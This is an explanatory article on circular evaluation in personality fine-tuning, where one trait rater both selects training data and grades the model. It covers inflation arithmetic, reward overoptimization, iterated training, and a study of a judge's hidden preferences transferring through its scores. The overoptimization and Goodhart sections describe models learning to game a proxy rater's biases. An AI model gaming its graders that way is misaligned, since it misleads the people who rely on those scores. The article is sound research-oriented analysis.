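# Circular evaluation in personality fine-tuning when the same trait rater selects the data and scores the model

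## How one trait rater comes to select the training data and grade the model

Personality fine-tuning is further training that gives a language model a chosen manner, such as talkative, calm or blunt. To check whether the training worked, developers often measure how strongly the model's replies express the trait with a trait rater, which is any automatic system that scores text for a personality trait. This evaluation is circular when the same rater also chose the training examples, because the model has then learned to produce text that this rater scores highly.

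Suppose a developer wants a highly extraverted chatbot. She writes 1,000 everyday prompts and has the starting model generate eight replies to each. A trait rater scores all 8,000 replies for extraversion, from 0 to 100. She keeps the highest-scoring reply to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on those 1,000 replies. Then she runs the old and new models on 200 fresh prompts and scores both sets of replies with the same rater. The average score is 52 for the old model and 81 for the new one.

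These numbers are invented, but the way the developer selects training data is close to published practice. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) used a language model to score five candidate replies at a time and trained on the best and the worst, but they used other models and people to grade the result. The developer in the example used the same rater for both steps, so she cannot tell from the score alone whether her 29 points reflect extraversion, some habit of wording that the rater scores as extraversion, or a mixture.

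### The trait, the raters and the training

The Big Five is a model of personality with five continuous scales: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Extraversion, for example, runs from quiet and reserved to sociable and assertive. People usually get their scores by marking on a questionnaire how well statements such as "has an assertive personality" describe them.

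Trait raters come in two main kinds. One is the trait classifier, a model that developers train on texts labelled with their authors' trait levels. A widely used source of such texts is the Essays corpus. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 2,467 essays of about 770 words each, with a yes-or-no label for each of the five traits. For extraversion, 1,276 essays are labelled yes and 1,191 no. A classifier trained on these labels estimates the probability that the author of a new text is an extravert.

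An LLM judge is a general language model with a written rubric in its prompt, so it needs no labelled text of its own. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), for instance, prompts GPT-4 to act as an expert psychologist and score another model's short free-text answers to questionnaire statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper calls GPT-4 an "objective judge", and GPT-4 is at least separate from the model under test. The evaluation could still be circular, however, if the judge also helped create or select the training data.

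The training itself usually takes one of two forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model trains on example answers, and each step adjusts its weights so that the next word of the example becomes a little more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs: a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same prompt. For any answer y, let Δ(y) be its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO then minimises

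−log σ( β [Δ(y_w) − Δ(y_l)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that governs how closely the model stays to its starting point. In words, training raises the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one, relative to where the model began. Our developer could switch to DPO by pairing the top reply to each prompt with the lowest of the eight.

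Neither method has a built-in definition of extraversion. Apart from what was already in the starting model, all the information about the trait comes from the choices of the selecting rater, which labels, filters or ranks the training data. The grading rater scores the fine-tuned model's outputs. In the example, the same rater does both.

### Why developers reuse the rater

The obvious reason to use the same rater twice is cost. By the time the developer has a fine-tuned model, she already has a working rater, and scoring another few hundred replies with it costs almost nothing. The alternative is to use human graders, as search engine research has done for decades. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) describes a spectrum from professional assessors, who are accurate and expensive, to crowd workers, who are cheaper but make more errors. In early experiments, language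 models performed about as well as crowd workers, potentially for less money.

Consistency is a good reason to use the same rater for selecting data and grading the model, because raters differ a good deal in how generous they are. In *PersonaArena*, a framework for testing role-play (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026), six LLM judges scored the same three transcripts from one model, and their averages ranged from 3.29 to 4.50. A developer who selects with one judge and grades with another can't compare the score of her training data with the score of her model.

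Text from people whose personality has been measured is also scarce. The Essays corpus is small. For *FATE-5*, Cho and colleagues drew about 16,000 examples from PANDORA, a collection of Reddit comments by users with known Big Five profiles, and roughly 30,000 from Big5Chat, where the label records the trait level that a speaker was instructed to show. Nor can a developer rely on an LLM that hasn't been trained to rate traits as a second rater. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) tested five models on Essays, PANDORA and a third corpus, MyPersonality, and no configuration predicted the traits reliably. Extraversion was among the harder traits to predict. A developer who finally has a working extraversion rater therefore has good reason to use it both to select the data and to score the model, and one who looks for a second rater may well find one trained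 on the same few corpora.

### What counts as circular, and four degrees of it

A trait rater that only selects the training data, or only grades the model, does not make the evaluation circular. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses an LLM judge only as a coarse three-bin filter for text that expresses a trait. Four human annotators checked a sample of 100 responses without seeing the judge's scores, and they saw a clear pole of the trait in 79 per cent of the responses.

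An evaluation of a fine-tuned model is circular when the grading rater and the selecting rater share a model, training data, labels or a rubric. An independent rater is a grading rater that shares none of these with the selecting rater. Circularity depends on how the pipeline was built, so it can be checked from good records. Every rater has some rater bias, which is the part of its score that depends consistently on something other than the trait. Inflation is the part of a measured gain that comes from rater bias the model has learned. A circular evaluation may contain a lot of inflation or very little.

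*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of this circularity in search systems. The researchers took the top 60 entries to a 2024 retrieval competition, re-sorted each system's results with an LLM rater called Umbrela, and then graded the new rankings with Umbrela as well. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under Umbrela's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human relevance labels. The re-sorting had also improved the rankings by the human labels, so the Umbrela scores reflected both real improvement and inflation. There is no reason to expect the two to be easier to separate in personality training.

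The overlap between two trait raters can be more or less visible. Four degrees are worth keeping apart:

1. The same rater does both jobs. Example: the developer's extraversion classifier picks the top replies and later produces the average of 81.
2. The same underlying model does both jobs under different prompts. Example: an LLM picks the more outgoing of two replies for the training set, and after training the same LLM marks replies on a 1-to-5 extraversion rubric.
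3. Two different raters learned from the same labelled corpus. Example: a team selects with a large classifier trained on Essays and grades with a small one, also trained on Essays.
4. Two raters have labels that descend from one earlier text model. Example: an old classifier labels a million posts, one rater trains on those posts, and the other trains on dialogues from a generator that learned from the same posts.

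The circularity in the second case is easy to miss because the two prompts look so different. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used GLM 4.5 Air to write the preferred answers for DPO under one prompt and to judge the trained models under others. Writing the preferred answers shapes the training data much as selecting them would. They warn that their model-based evaluations "may introduce bias and circularity" and recommend using human raters and repeating the evaluations with other judges.

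Two raters trained on the same corpus can share errors even if they have different architectures, makers and names. If the extraverts in those essays happened to write more about parties, both classifiers can learn to score mentions of parties as extraversion. Shared ancestry is even harder to notice, because the two training sets may have no sentences in common. A shared rubric can accompany any of these or occur alone, since two unrelated LLMs can make the same mistake if they use the same badly worded rubric.

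In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem, in which one LLM writes the training data and a related LLM judges the student model. The two LLMs can be the same model, one can inherit from the other (by fine-tuning or by training on its outputs), or both can belong to one model family. The judge's bias was larger when the relation was closer, but it also varied a lot when the two were the same model. They trained students on data from different LLMs and measured how far each LLM, as judge, favoured the student trained on its own data. With Mistral-7B as the student, this bias averaged 23.6 per cent for the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 and about zero for GPT-4o with Llama 3.3. By analogy with these generators and judges, the order of the list above is a reasonable guess at the order of risk, but a poor guide to the size of the inflation in any one pipeline.

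All four share an underlying overlap that changing LLM judges does not remove. *Beyond Recall* (2026) used a panel of judges from several providers and still lists as a limitation that LLMs wrote the questions, gave the answers and did the judging. A mixed panel addresses the problem of judges favouring models from their own provider, but it cannot show that people would agree with the panel.

### Held-out prompts and held-out raters

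The developer in the example did use new prompts for her 200-prompt test, which is the basic safeguard in machine learning. This works against memorised answers, because a model that has only stored its training replies will do badly on prompts it hasn't seen.

Testing on new prompts does not remove the rater's bias. Suppose a researcher's classifier gives extra points for exclamation marks, whatever the reply is about. The top-scoring replies will then contain more of them, and fine-tuning will teach the model to use more of them. The habit will also appear in replies to new prompts, where the same classifier will again give it extra points. New prompts test whether the learned behaviour generalises, but a learned rater bias can generalise just as well as a trait. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs to grade the model with a held-out rater, one that had no part, direct or inherited,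 in choosing the data.

Shi and colleagues used the same framework to select training data and to score the trained model. They ranked role-play transcripts by their judges' scores, fine-tuned a small model (Qwen3-8B) on the top 50, and tested it on scenarios it had not seen. The average score rose by about 22 per cent, and by about 28 per cent after a further round of DPO. Part of that gain looks real, because the tuned model also improved on two outside benchmarks; on one of them, PersonaGym, its score rose from 3.66 to 4.09 after both rounds. The unseen scenarios could not have supported this reading, because they were scored within the framework that selected the data.

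An evaluation is circular when the same rater selects the training data and scores the model, even if every test question is new. Training on questionnaire items that later serve as the test is a different fault, which can be fixed by holding some items out of training, as Rajput and colleagues did when they split their questionnaire roughly in half.

### The objection that the rubric defines the trait

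One can argue that selecting the data and grading the model with the same rubric is not circular. Someone has to define extraverted text, and the rubric is that definition. On this view, a developer who uses it for both steps is like a typing teacher who drills students for speed and then reports their speed. A higher rubric score is a real gain in extraversion, because there is no separate quantity that the score could get wrong.

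This is right about one kind of claim. If the developer reports that her model's average on this rubric, as this rater applies it, rose from 52 to 81, the statement is true and circularity is no objection to it. But she could claim no more than that, and the claim is narrower than it sounds because the score depends on a particular model under a particular prompt. Di Cursi and colleagues found that adding linguistic and psychological cues to the prompt made their models more likely to label a trait as present. If the score defined the trait, changing the prompt would have made the same writers more extraverted.

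Most people who fine-tune for personality want to claim that a person who talks to the model will find it outgoing. A rubric score is only evidence of how people perceive the model's personality. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two LLM judges from different companies and found their Big Five scores consistent, but it still calls the results LLM-based estimates and does not claim that human annotators would perceive the dialogues the same way.

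Only human ratings can show whether a trait score matches what people perceive. *PERSONA* (2026), which names "evaluation circularity" as a concern, had three human experts rate 200 responses and found that two LLM judges each correlated with the experts' consensus at above 0.87. That is good support for those judges on those responses, but the search experiment gives reason to doubt that the agreement would hold for a model trained on a judge's own selections. On the original systems, Umbrela's ranking agreed with the human ranking at 0.84 on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order. After Dietz and colleagues re-sorted every system's results with Umbrela, agreement fell to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20 systems. Because a rater's agreement with people can fall once someone optimises against it, a human check of a fine-tuned model has to use that model's replies.

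## Why fine-tuning on data a rater selected raises that rater's scores

Simple arithmetic explains much of why a model trained on a rater's selections scores well with that rater. Write the score of a single text as

S = T + B + E

where S is the score, T is how strongly the text expresses the trait, B is the rater bias and E is random error. Measure each part from its average over the starting model's replies, so that all of them average zero before any selection. Suppose a classifier scores one reply 3 points above average. The reply might be 1 point more extraverted than usual, gain 1.5 points for its exclamation marks, and owe the last half point to luck. The developer sees only the 3.

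An LLM judge's random error is visible when it gives the same text 70 on one run and 75 on the next. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, but it has random error too, because an odd combination of words can raise one reply's score and appear in hardly any other reply. E is the part of the score that does not recur in new text, while B recurs because it follows a pattern, such as length or punctuation. What counts as E or B depends on the student, meaning the model being trained. A student with 100,000 examples may learn patterns too faint to learn from 1,000, so some of what was E with the smaller dataset becomes B.

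### What selection does to each part

A developer who keeps the high-scoring replies selects for high T, B and E, since each part raises the score. The more a part varies between replies, the more selection raises it. If every reply had the same B, for example, selection could not favor replies with more bias.

Suppose the three parts are independent and each follows a normal distribution. Then among texts with score s,

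average T = s × Var(T) / Var(S), where Var(S) = Var(T) + Var(B) + Var(E)

Let c = Var(T)/Var(S). The covariance of T − cS with S is Var(T) − c·Var(S), which is zero. Because the variables are jointly normal, zero covariance means that T − cS is independent of S, so selecting on S leaves the average of T − cS at zero. After selection, the average of T is therefore c times the average of S. The same steps give the averages of B and E, with Var(B) or Var(E) in place of Var(T).

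Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave this identity for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a rater that learns from comparisons between answers, and its scores are then used as the target for training another model. They interpret the identity to mean that selection pressure splits between the real quantity and the noise in proportion to their variances.

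Now put in numbers. Let Var(T) = 1, Var(B) = 0.5 and Var(E) = 0.5, so Var(S) = 2 and the standard deviation of S is 1.41. The developer keeps the top 10 per cent of texts. In a normal distribution the top tenth lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 2.48 points. Half of that goes to T and a quarter each to B and E, so the kept texts are 1.24 higher in the trait, 0.62 higher in bias and 0.62 higher in luck. (One point equals one standard deviation of the trait among the original replies.)

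A student model fine-tuned on the selected examples can learn what they have in common. They are more outgoing than usual (T) and have more of whatever the rater wrongly rewards (B). The chance errors that raised some scores (E) differ from text to text, so the student can't learn them. If it copies the shared features perfectly, its new replies will be 1.24 higher in T, 0.62 higher in B and no higher in E. The selecting rater will measure a gain of 1.86, while a rater without that bias will measure 1.24. The difference of 0.62, a third of the measured gain, is inflation.

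The student also scores lower than its training data, 1.86 against 2.48, even though it learned everything there was to learn. This is regression to the mean. The selected texts scored high partly by chance, and that part of the score does not carry over to new texts. A developer who doesn't expect the drop may mistake it for undertraining and run more epochs, which at best teaches the student to memorise specific replies.

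The search experiment by Dietz and colleagues had less room for such a drop. Umbrela re-sorted documents and then graded the same documents, so if it labels a document the same way twice, any chance error that raised the document's rank also raises its grade. In the worked example, grading the kept texts would show a gain of 2.48 when the real gain is 1.24, so half of the measured gain would be false. Fine-tuning should inflate scores somewhat less than re-sorting in this respect, because the model has to write new text.

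### The inflation share and the cut-off

A stricter cut-off gives larger gains, but under these assumptions it does not change the proportion of inflation. T and B both grow in step with the average score of the kept texts, so that average cancels:

inflation share = Var(B) / (Var(T) + Var(B))

With the variances above the share is 0.5/1.5, or one third, for every cut-off.

| Texts kept | Average score of kept texts | Gain, selecting rater | Gain, rater without the bias | Inflation share |
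|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 1/3 |
| Best of eight per prompt | 2.01 | 1.51 | 1.01 | 1/3 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.86 | 1.24 | 1/3 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 2.83 | 1.88 | 1/3 |

When the rater selects the best of eight replies to each prompt, only the variances among replies to the same prompt matter. Some prompts may draw out livelier answers than others, but that variation doesn't affect which reply is selected.

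Random error does not appear in the formula. Suppose the developer runs her LLM judge many times on each reply and averages the scores until Var(E) is practically zero. With the top 10 per cent kept, the measured gain rises from 1.86 to 2.15 and the real gain from 1.24 to 1.43. Averaging is therefore worthwhile, but a third of the measured gain is still inflation. A rater's high repeatability does not rule out this inflation, because bias is as consistent across repeated ratings as the trait is.

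Two of the assumptions are questionable even for mild selection. One is that T and B are independent. Outgoing replies may well contain more exclamation marks than other replies do. If T and B have covariance c, the share becomes (Var(B) + c) / (Var(T) + Var(B) + 2c). With c = 0.25 in the example, it rises modestly, from 33 to 37.5 per cent.

The assumption that the student learns T and B equally well matters more. If the student learns all of the bias but only 60 per cent of the trait, the real gain falls to 0.74, the inflation stays at 0.62, and inflation's share of the total gain rises to 45 per cent. Punctuation is presumably easier to imitate than sociability, so the formula, which describes only the mixture in the data, seems more likely to understate that share than to overstate it.

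### Where the formula breaks down

The constant share assumes a normal distribution, which has thin tails. Suppose one reply in ten thousand repeats "Party!" for a whole page and the classifier gives it an enormous score. A few such pages hardly matter if the developer keeps the top tenth of replies, but if she generates a million and keeps the top hundred, her training data may consist entirely of these pages.

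*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses how the average true value of the kept items changes as the selection threshold rises without limit. It treats the score as true value plus a single error term, which here would be B and E together. One theorem covers independent errors with a heavy tail, meaning that an extreme total almost always comes from one extreme value and not from several moderately large ones. If the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of the kept items falls back to the average for all items, and selection raises only the error. If the extreme errors come from a pattern that the student can learn, the inflation share approaches 100 per cent.

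A companion theorem gives a more favorable result. If the error is independent and its tail is thinner than any exponential, as a normal tail is, the true value of the kept items grows without bound as selection gets stricter, provided that the true value has no upper limit. That last condition is doubtful for a personality trait. A reply to a question about train times can only be so outgoing, and once T reaches its ceiling, stricter selection adds only bias. The inflation share then rises even though the error has a thin tail.

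Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which kind of tail occurs in practice. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence both theorems need probably fails in practice. A trait rater with a fixed scale, such as 0 to 100, cannot have a truly heavy tail, but when many replies tie at 100, the score no longer ranks them.

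The variance formula is a reasonable first guess for ordinary filtering, such as keeping the best of eight replies or the top tenth, because the normal approximation is most likely to hold in that part of the distribution.

### Preference pairs

When the developer pairs the best and worst of eight replies for DPO, the student learns from the contrast between them. The gap in their scores, S, is the sum of the gaps in trait (T), bias (B) and luck (E). Taking the difference between two independent replies doubles the variance of each component, so their proportions stay the same. In the worked example, the top and bottom replies differ by an average of 4.03 points, of which 2.01 come from trait, 1.01 from bias and 1.01 from luck.

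A researcher might also discard pairs of replies with close scores, because the rater often ranks these in the wrong order. The higher-scoring reply is the more extraverted one in 75 per cent of random pairs and in 98 per cent of pairs with a gap of 4 points. But it also benefits more from the rater's bias in 67 per cent of random pairs and in 88 per cent of pairs with a gap of 4 points. Discarding close pairs therefore trains the model more consistently towards both the trait and the bias.

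SFT trains the student to match its examples, so the averages of the kept data are a natural target. The DPO loss has no such target and keeps falling as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, even if the student is already more extraverted, or uses more exclamation marks, than the preferred replies. A DPO model's gain can therefore exceed the figures for its training data in T, in B or in both, and the variance formula no longer determines the proportion between them.

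### Repeated rounds

A developer who likes the result may repeat the process by generating replies with the tuned model, scoring them, and fine-tuning on the best. How much a second round adds depends on how varied the tuned model's replies are. If they vary as much as the original model's did, each round adds 1.24 of trait and 0.62 of bias. If they vary only as much as the filtered training data, the second round adds about 0.64 of trait and 0.32 of bias. The two-round totals are then 1.88 and 0.94, about what a single round that kept the top 1 per cent would have given.

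The inflation share stays at a third either way, but the absolute inflation grows with every round, and the replies move further from the text the rater was checked on. Eventually the trait can't increase any further or the rater misjudges the replies badly, and the inflation share rises.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used more than 1,000 models to test whether traits also grow when a model trains on its own output without using trait scores to select the data. ("Idempotent" means that doing it again changes nothing.) They first trained a model to show one of seven tendencies, including sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism called "lucky". Each generation then answered open-ended prompts, and its answers became the training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored each generation's answers for the trait from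 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if its score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's in the fourth cycle or later.

With SFT, where each generation started again from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough data, the "bliss" persona, which was mystical and effusive, survived 20 cycles without growing. Where a trait did grow, small changes could stop it. The "lucky" trait grew when the chain started with 24 seed examples and died out when it started with 26. In a related set-up where the models wrote free-form documents, 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait. The researchers also repeated SFT cases of amplification with new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the first trained model, and in 1 of 170 that retrained that model too.

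The S = T + B + E model predicts this. A student trained on an unselected sample of its predecessor's text should not score higher than its predecessor on average, and imperfect copying will tend to lower its score. For scores to rise, something must favor higher-scoring text, and in the developer's pipeline the rater does this when it selects the data.

DPO could strengthen traits even when no rater selected the data. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. When they carried the weights over from cycle to cycle, the traits grew reliably, in some runs until the model expressed them in an extreme form. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, the traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second cycle. Restarting from the original weights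 therefore looks like an easy precaution for someone who plans several rounds of personality training.

In an SFT run where "lucky" amplified, GPT-4o-mini rated the final model close to the maximum for luckiness, even though its answers had become little more than strings of lucky emojis. This shows that text nobody would want can get a very high trait score, although the evaluation was not circular, because GPT-4o-mini had not filtered the data. A drop in the separate coherence score revealed the problem. In the DPO runs, coherence scores dropped much less, even as the sentences shrank to fragments.

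### Reinforcement learning and reward overoptimization

Researchers have studied the general problem longest in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns from human preferences and a language model is then trained to get a high reward. The standard early measurement is by Gao and colleagues (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They labelled pairs of answers with this "gold" model, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then trained a language model to raise the proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

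The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, which they called overoptimization. They measured the distance travelled with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that says how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. With d for the square root of that divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n selection: d (α − β d)

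reinforcement learning: d (α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial rise and β sets the later decline. Both depend on the sizes of the reward model and its training set.

The normal model doesn't explain the decline in real gain, because in that model real gain always increases with measured gain. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers that have drifted away from anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and training will then push the language model past the length where longer answers are better. In a personality pipeline, the same decline would mean that the model seems less extraverted to people while its extraversion score goes up.

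Filtering usually exerts less pressure than reinforcement learning because it can only choose among replies that the starting model already writes. If a bizarre text that the rater scores very highly turns up once in a million samples, it will almost never appear in a set of eight. Reinforcement learning can reach such text in small steps, because each update makes slightly odder text more common, and the updated model then writes the next batch of samples, which contains even odder text.

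The KL divergence puts numbers on the difference. Choosing the best of n replies moves the distribution by

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.2 for n = 8 and only 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. In their reinforcement learning runs without a penalty on divergence, the figure grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled answers as independent draws from a normal distribution and proved that a divergence of K can raise the true score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. For the best of eight, that limit is 1.55 standard deviations. Selecting with a flawless rater would raise the true score by 1.42, and selecting with the rater in the worked example raises it by 1.01.

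"Less pressure" needs a qualification. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, since reinforcement learning used far more of it to reach the same reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning showed the larger gap between the two scores early on, but it also reached a higher peak gold score. A point of proxy score gained by filtering is therefore not much more trustworthy than one gained by reinforcement learning. Filtering is safer mainly because it stops raising the proxy score sooner, and a developer who filters thousands of candidates per prompt, or filters for many rounds, loses that protection.

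Gao and colleagues saw that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, but they found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues later proposed that the achievable true gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the rater. They tested the dependence on M using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. The predicted curve fitted closely for both best-of-n selection and an idealised form of reinforcement learning.

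Taken at face value, the formula implies that the ceiling rises very slowly, by about 40 per cent for 500 times as many comparisons, and that optimising much beyond log M adds risk without benefit. Labelled essays are not pairwise comparisons, so these numbers do not transfer directly to a classifier trained on the Essays corpus. Still, a rater trained on a couple of thousand labels probably cannot withstand much optimisation.

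The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is to collect new preferences on the latest model's answers and retrain the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small models, using a larger reward model instead of people to supply the preferences. The gap between proxy and true score narrowed with each round, and pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best. For most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

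The fresh labels in that experiment came from the stand-in for people, so each round corrected the reward model where the last round had exploited it. A developer who scores a new batch with the same extraversion classifier gets the same bias again and corrects nothing, so the result doesn't support repeated rounds of filtering with a fixed trait rater. Gao and colleagues had already worked out, under simplifying assumptions, that even fresh labels reduce only the decline that comes from drifting off the training data. They don't reduce the loss from selecting on noise, which the variance formula describes.

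### A judge's own trait can travel through its scores

So far B has stood for scoring habits that someone might spot by reading the selected texts, but it may also include preferences that leave no visible trace in them. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of invented words or of plain numbers such as 3.47. An LLM judge, which had been given a favourite animal through its system prompt or through fine-tuning, scored the lists. The students received only the scores from the judge, and the task rules kept the animals' names out of the lists.

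The researchers trained each student with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The student made eight attempts at each prompt, and training shifted it towards those that scored above the group's average. The reward was the probability that the judge, as a language model, assigned to the list. Each run was paired with another that started from the same weights but used a judge with a different favourite animal. After 80 steps, the researchers compared the probabilities that the two students assigned to each animal's name as the answer to questions about preferences.

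The experiment covered 48 combinations of two students, two ways of making the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two combinations failed a check on the validity of the lists. In 17 of the other 46, the student had shifted towards its judge's animal, at a false-discovery rate of 5 per cent. Six of those 17 used only lists of numbers. The researchers could partly trace how the shift happened. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and in the number lists each animal prompt was associated with a slight preference for larger or smaller numbers.

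A further experiment supports the claim that the scores transmitted the preference. For two of the combinations, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and trained the students on the average of the two scores, which removes only what the judges disagree about. The transfer disappeared, although the students moved as far from their starting point as before. The disagreement removed by averaging made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance.

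A repeat of the experiment used judges with a preference for being rude, harsh or persuasive, which is closer to personality training. At the end of training, six of twelve combinations showed a reliable shift, but two of those six shifted away from the judge's preference. In three combinations, all with the same student model, the answers implied by the student's probabilities moved toward the judge's preference by up to one percentage point.

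These effects are tiny. In the animal experiments, the relative probability of the two names typically differed by about 7 per cent between the twin runs. The animal the student named in its answer changed in only two combinations, and neither change held up after correction for the number of combinations tested. The students had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and their judges were copies of the same base model. When the researchers used a judge from another model family, or a larger judge with 8 billion parameters, they detected no transfer in any single combination. The reward was a raw probability, whereas an LLM judge in a personality pipeline usually gives a score on a rubric.

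The result weakens one common reassurance, that a developer has read the selected examples and found nothing in them except the trait, but it does not show that an irritable judge will make a chatbot irritable. Filtering might also transfer a rater's preference, since a filter uses only the order of the scores, and in two combinations the transfer survived when Kim and Choi replaced the scores with ranks. But they did not test filtering, and a single pass of it puts less pressure on the model than 80 steps of reinforcement learning. The case to watch is a starting model that rates its own replies for the training set, because the rater and the student are then the same model, as they were in the runs where the preference transferred.

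## Surface features that trait classifiers and LLM judges reward

A trait classifier learns any pattern in its training text that correlates with the labels, whether it expresses the trait or only reflects the writers' circumstances. An LLM judge uses associations learned from a much larger body of text. Either can reward wording that has little to do with the trait.

### What a classifier learns from personality labels

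Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, built a trait rater from the status messages of 66,732 Facebook users who had also completed a Big Five questionnaire. Their program counted words, short phrases, emoticons, punctuation such as "!!!", and 2,000 topics (clusters of words that tend to appear in the same messages), which gave 51,060 features for each user. They discarded features with little or no relation to the trait, compressed the rest, and fitted a regression to predict the questionnaire score. This procedure does not distinguish words that express extraversion from words that extraverts merely have more occasion to use.

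In messages from 4,824 other users, high predicted extraversion was associated with "party", "stoked", "best", "love" and smiley faces, and low predicted extraversion with "computer", "book", "chemistry", "probably" and "suppose". Some of these associations plainly reflect sociability. But a chatbot should also say "probably" when it is uncertain, and this rater would treat the word as a sign of introversion.

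Other kinds of writing show similar patterns. In 2010 the psychologist Tal Yarkoni compared personality scores with word use in nearly 700 blogs. University of Colorado Boulder's *Bloggers' word choice bares their personalities* and The Psychologist list some of the strongest correlations.

Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025), in *Text speaks louder*, studied more recent classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two language models often used for classification, on the Essays corpus, separately for each trait. They then used a method called integrated gradients to score how far each word pushed the classifier towards its decision. The table lists some of their high-scoring words beside the words from the blogs.

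| Trait | More common in blogs by high scorers | More common in blogs by low scorers | Influential in the Essays classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | folk, humans, poet, art, ink | words about home and family | college, class, music |
| Conscientiousness | completed, adventure | boring, stupid | work, homework, assignment |
| Extraversion | bar, drinks, restaurant, dancing | computer | sorority, college, football, weekend |
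| Agreeableness | wonderful, together, visiting, spring | porn | right, class, think, hate |
| Neuroticism | awful, lazy, worse, depressing, irony | invited | hate, hurt, wrong, love |

The correlations in the blogs are weak. Extraversion correlated at 0.10 with the share of positive-emotion words and at 0.15 with the share of words about friends. A list of top words can also mislead if it leaves out the direction of the correlation. The university's list has "stupid" and "boring" under conscientiousness, although conscientious bloggers used both words less than others.

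Many of the words in the Essays column are about college. The writers had 20 minutes to write whatever came to mind, and Saeteros and colleagues acknowledge that the college words reflect who took part. They also suggest that "college" and "class" may point to intellectual curiosity in open people. That reading seems generous, because a simple comparison of word use in the same essays found "class" and "school" more typical of less open writers. Integrated gradients can show that a word mattered to a classifier, but someone still has to judge whether the word is good evidence of the trait.

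The topics people write about can reflect where they live. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, a 2013 study of 75,000 Facebook users, found that people at high elevations write about mountains. If people in a mountain region also happened to score high on a trait, a classifier could learn to score text higher on that trait when it mentions mountains.

### How well text predicts a trait

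The Facebook rater's predictions correlated with users' own questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.42 for extraversion, 0.37 for conscientiousness, and 0.35 for both agreeableness and neuroticism. A correlation of 0.42 means the two scores share about 18 per cent of their variance. It falls within the range of 0.40 to 0.60 that Park and colleagues give as usual for agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by someone who knows them well.

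The predictions also separated the traits less well than the questionnaires did. Conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated at 0.17 in the questionnaires but at 0.44 in the predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that both predictions depend on the same words of praise and complaint, such as "wonderful" and "bullshit". A developer who selects for agreeableness with such a rater may get a model that is more positive about everything, and its conscientiousness score may also rise.

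These correlations set a practical limit on the accuracy of trait raters, because a person's writing contains only so much information about their questionnaire answers. The limit isn't fixed, and *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites one Facebook study with correlations between 0.54 and 0.63. But the users in the study by Park and colleagues wrote about 4,100 words each on average, and an 80-word chatbot reply gives a rater far less information.

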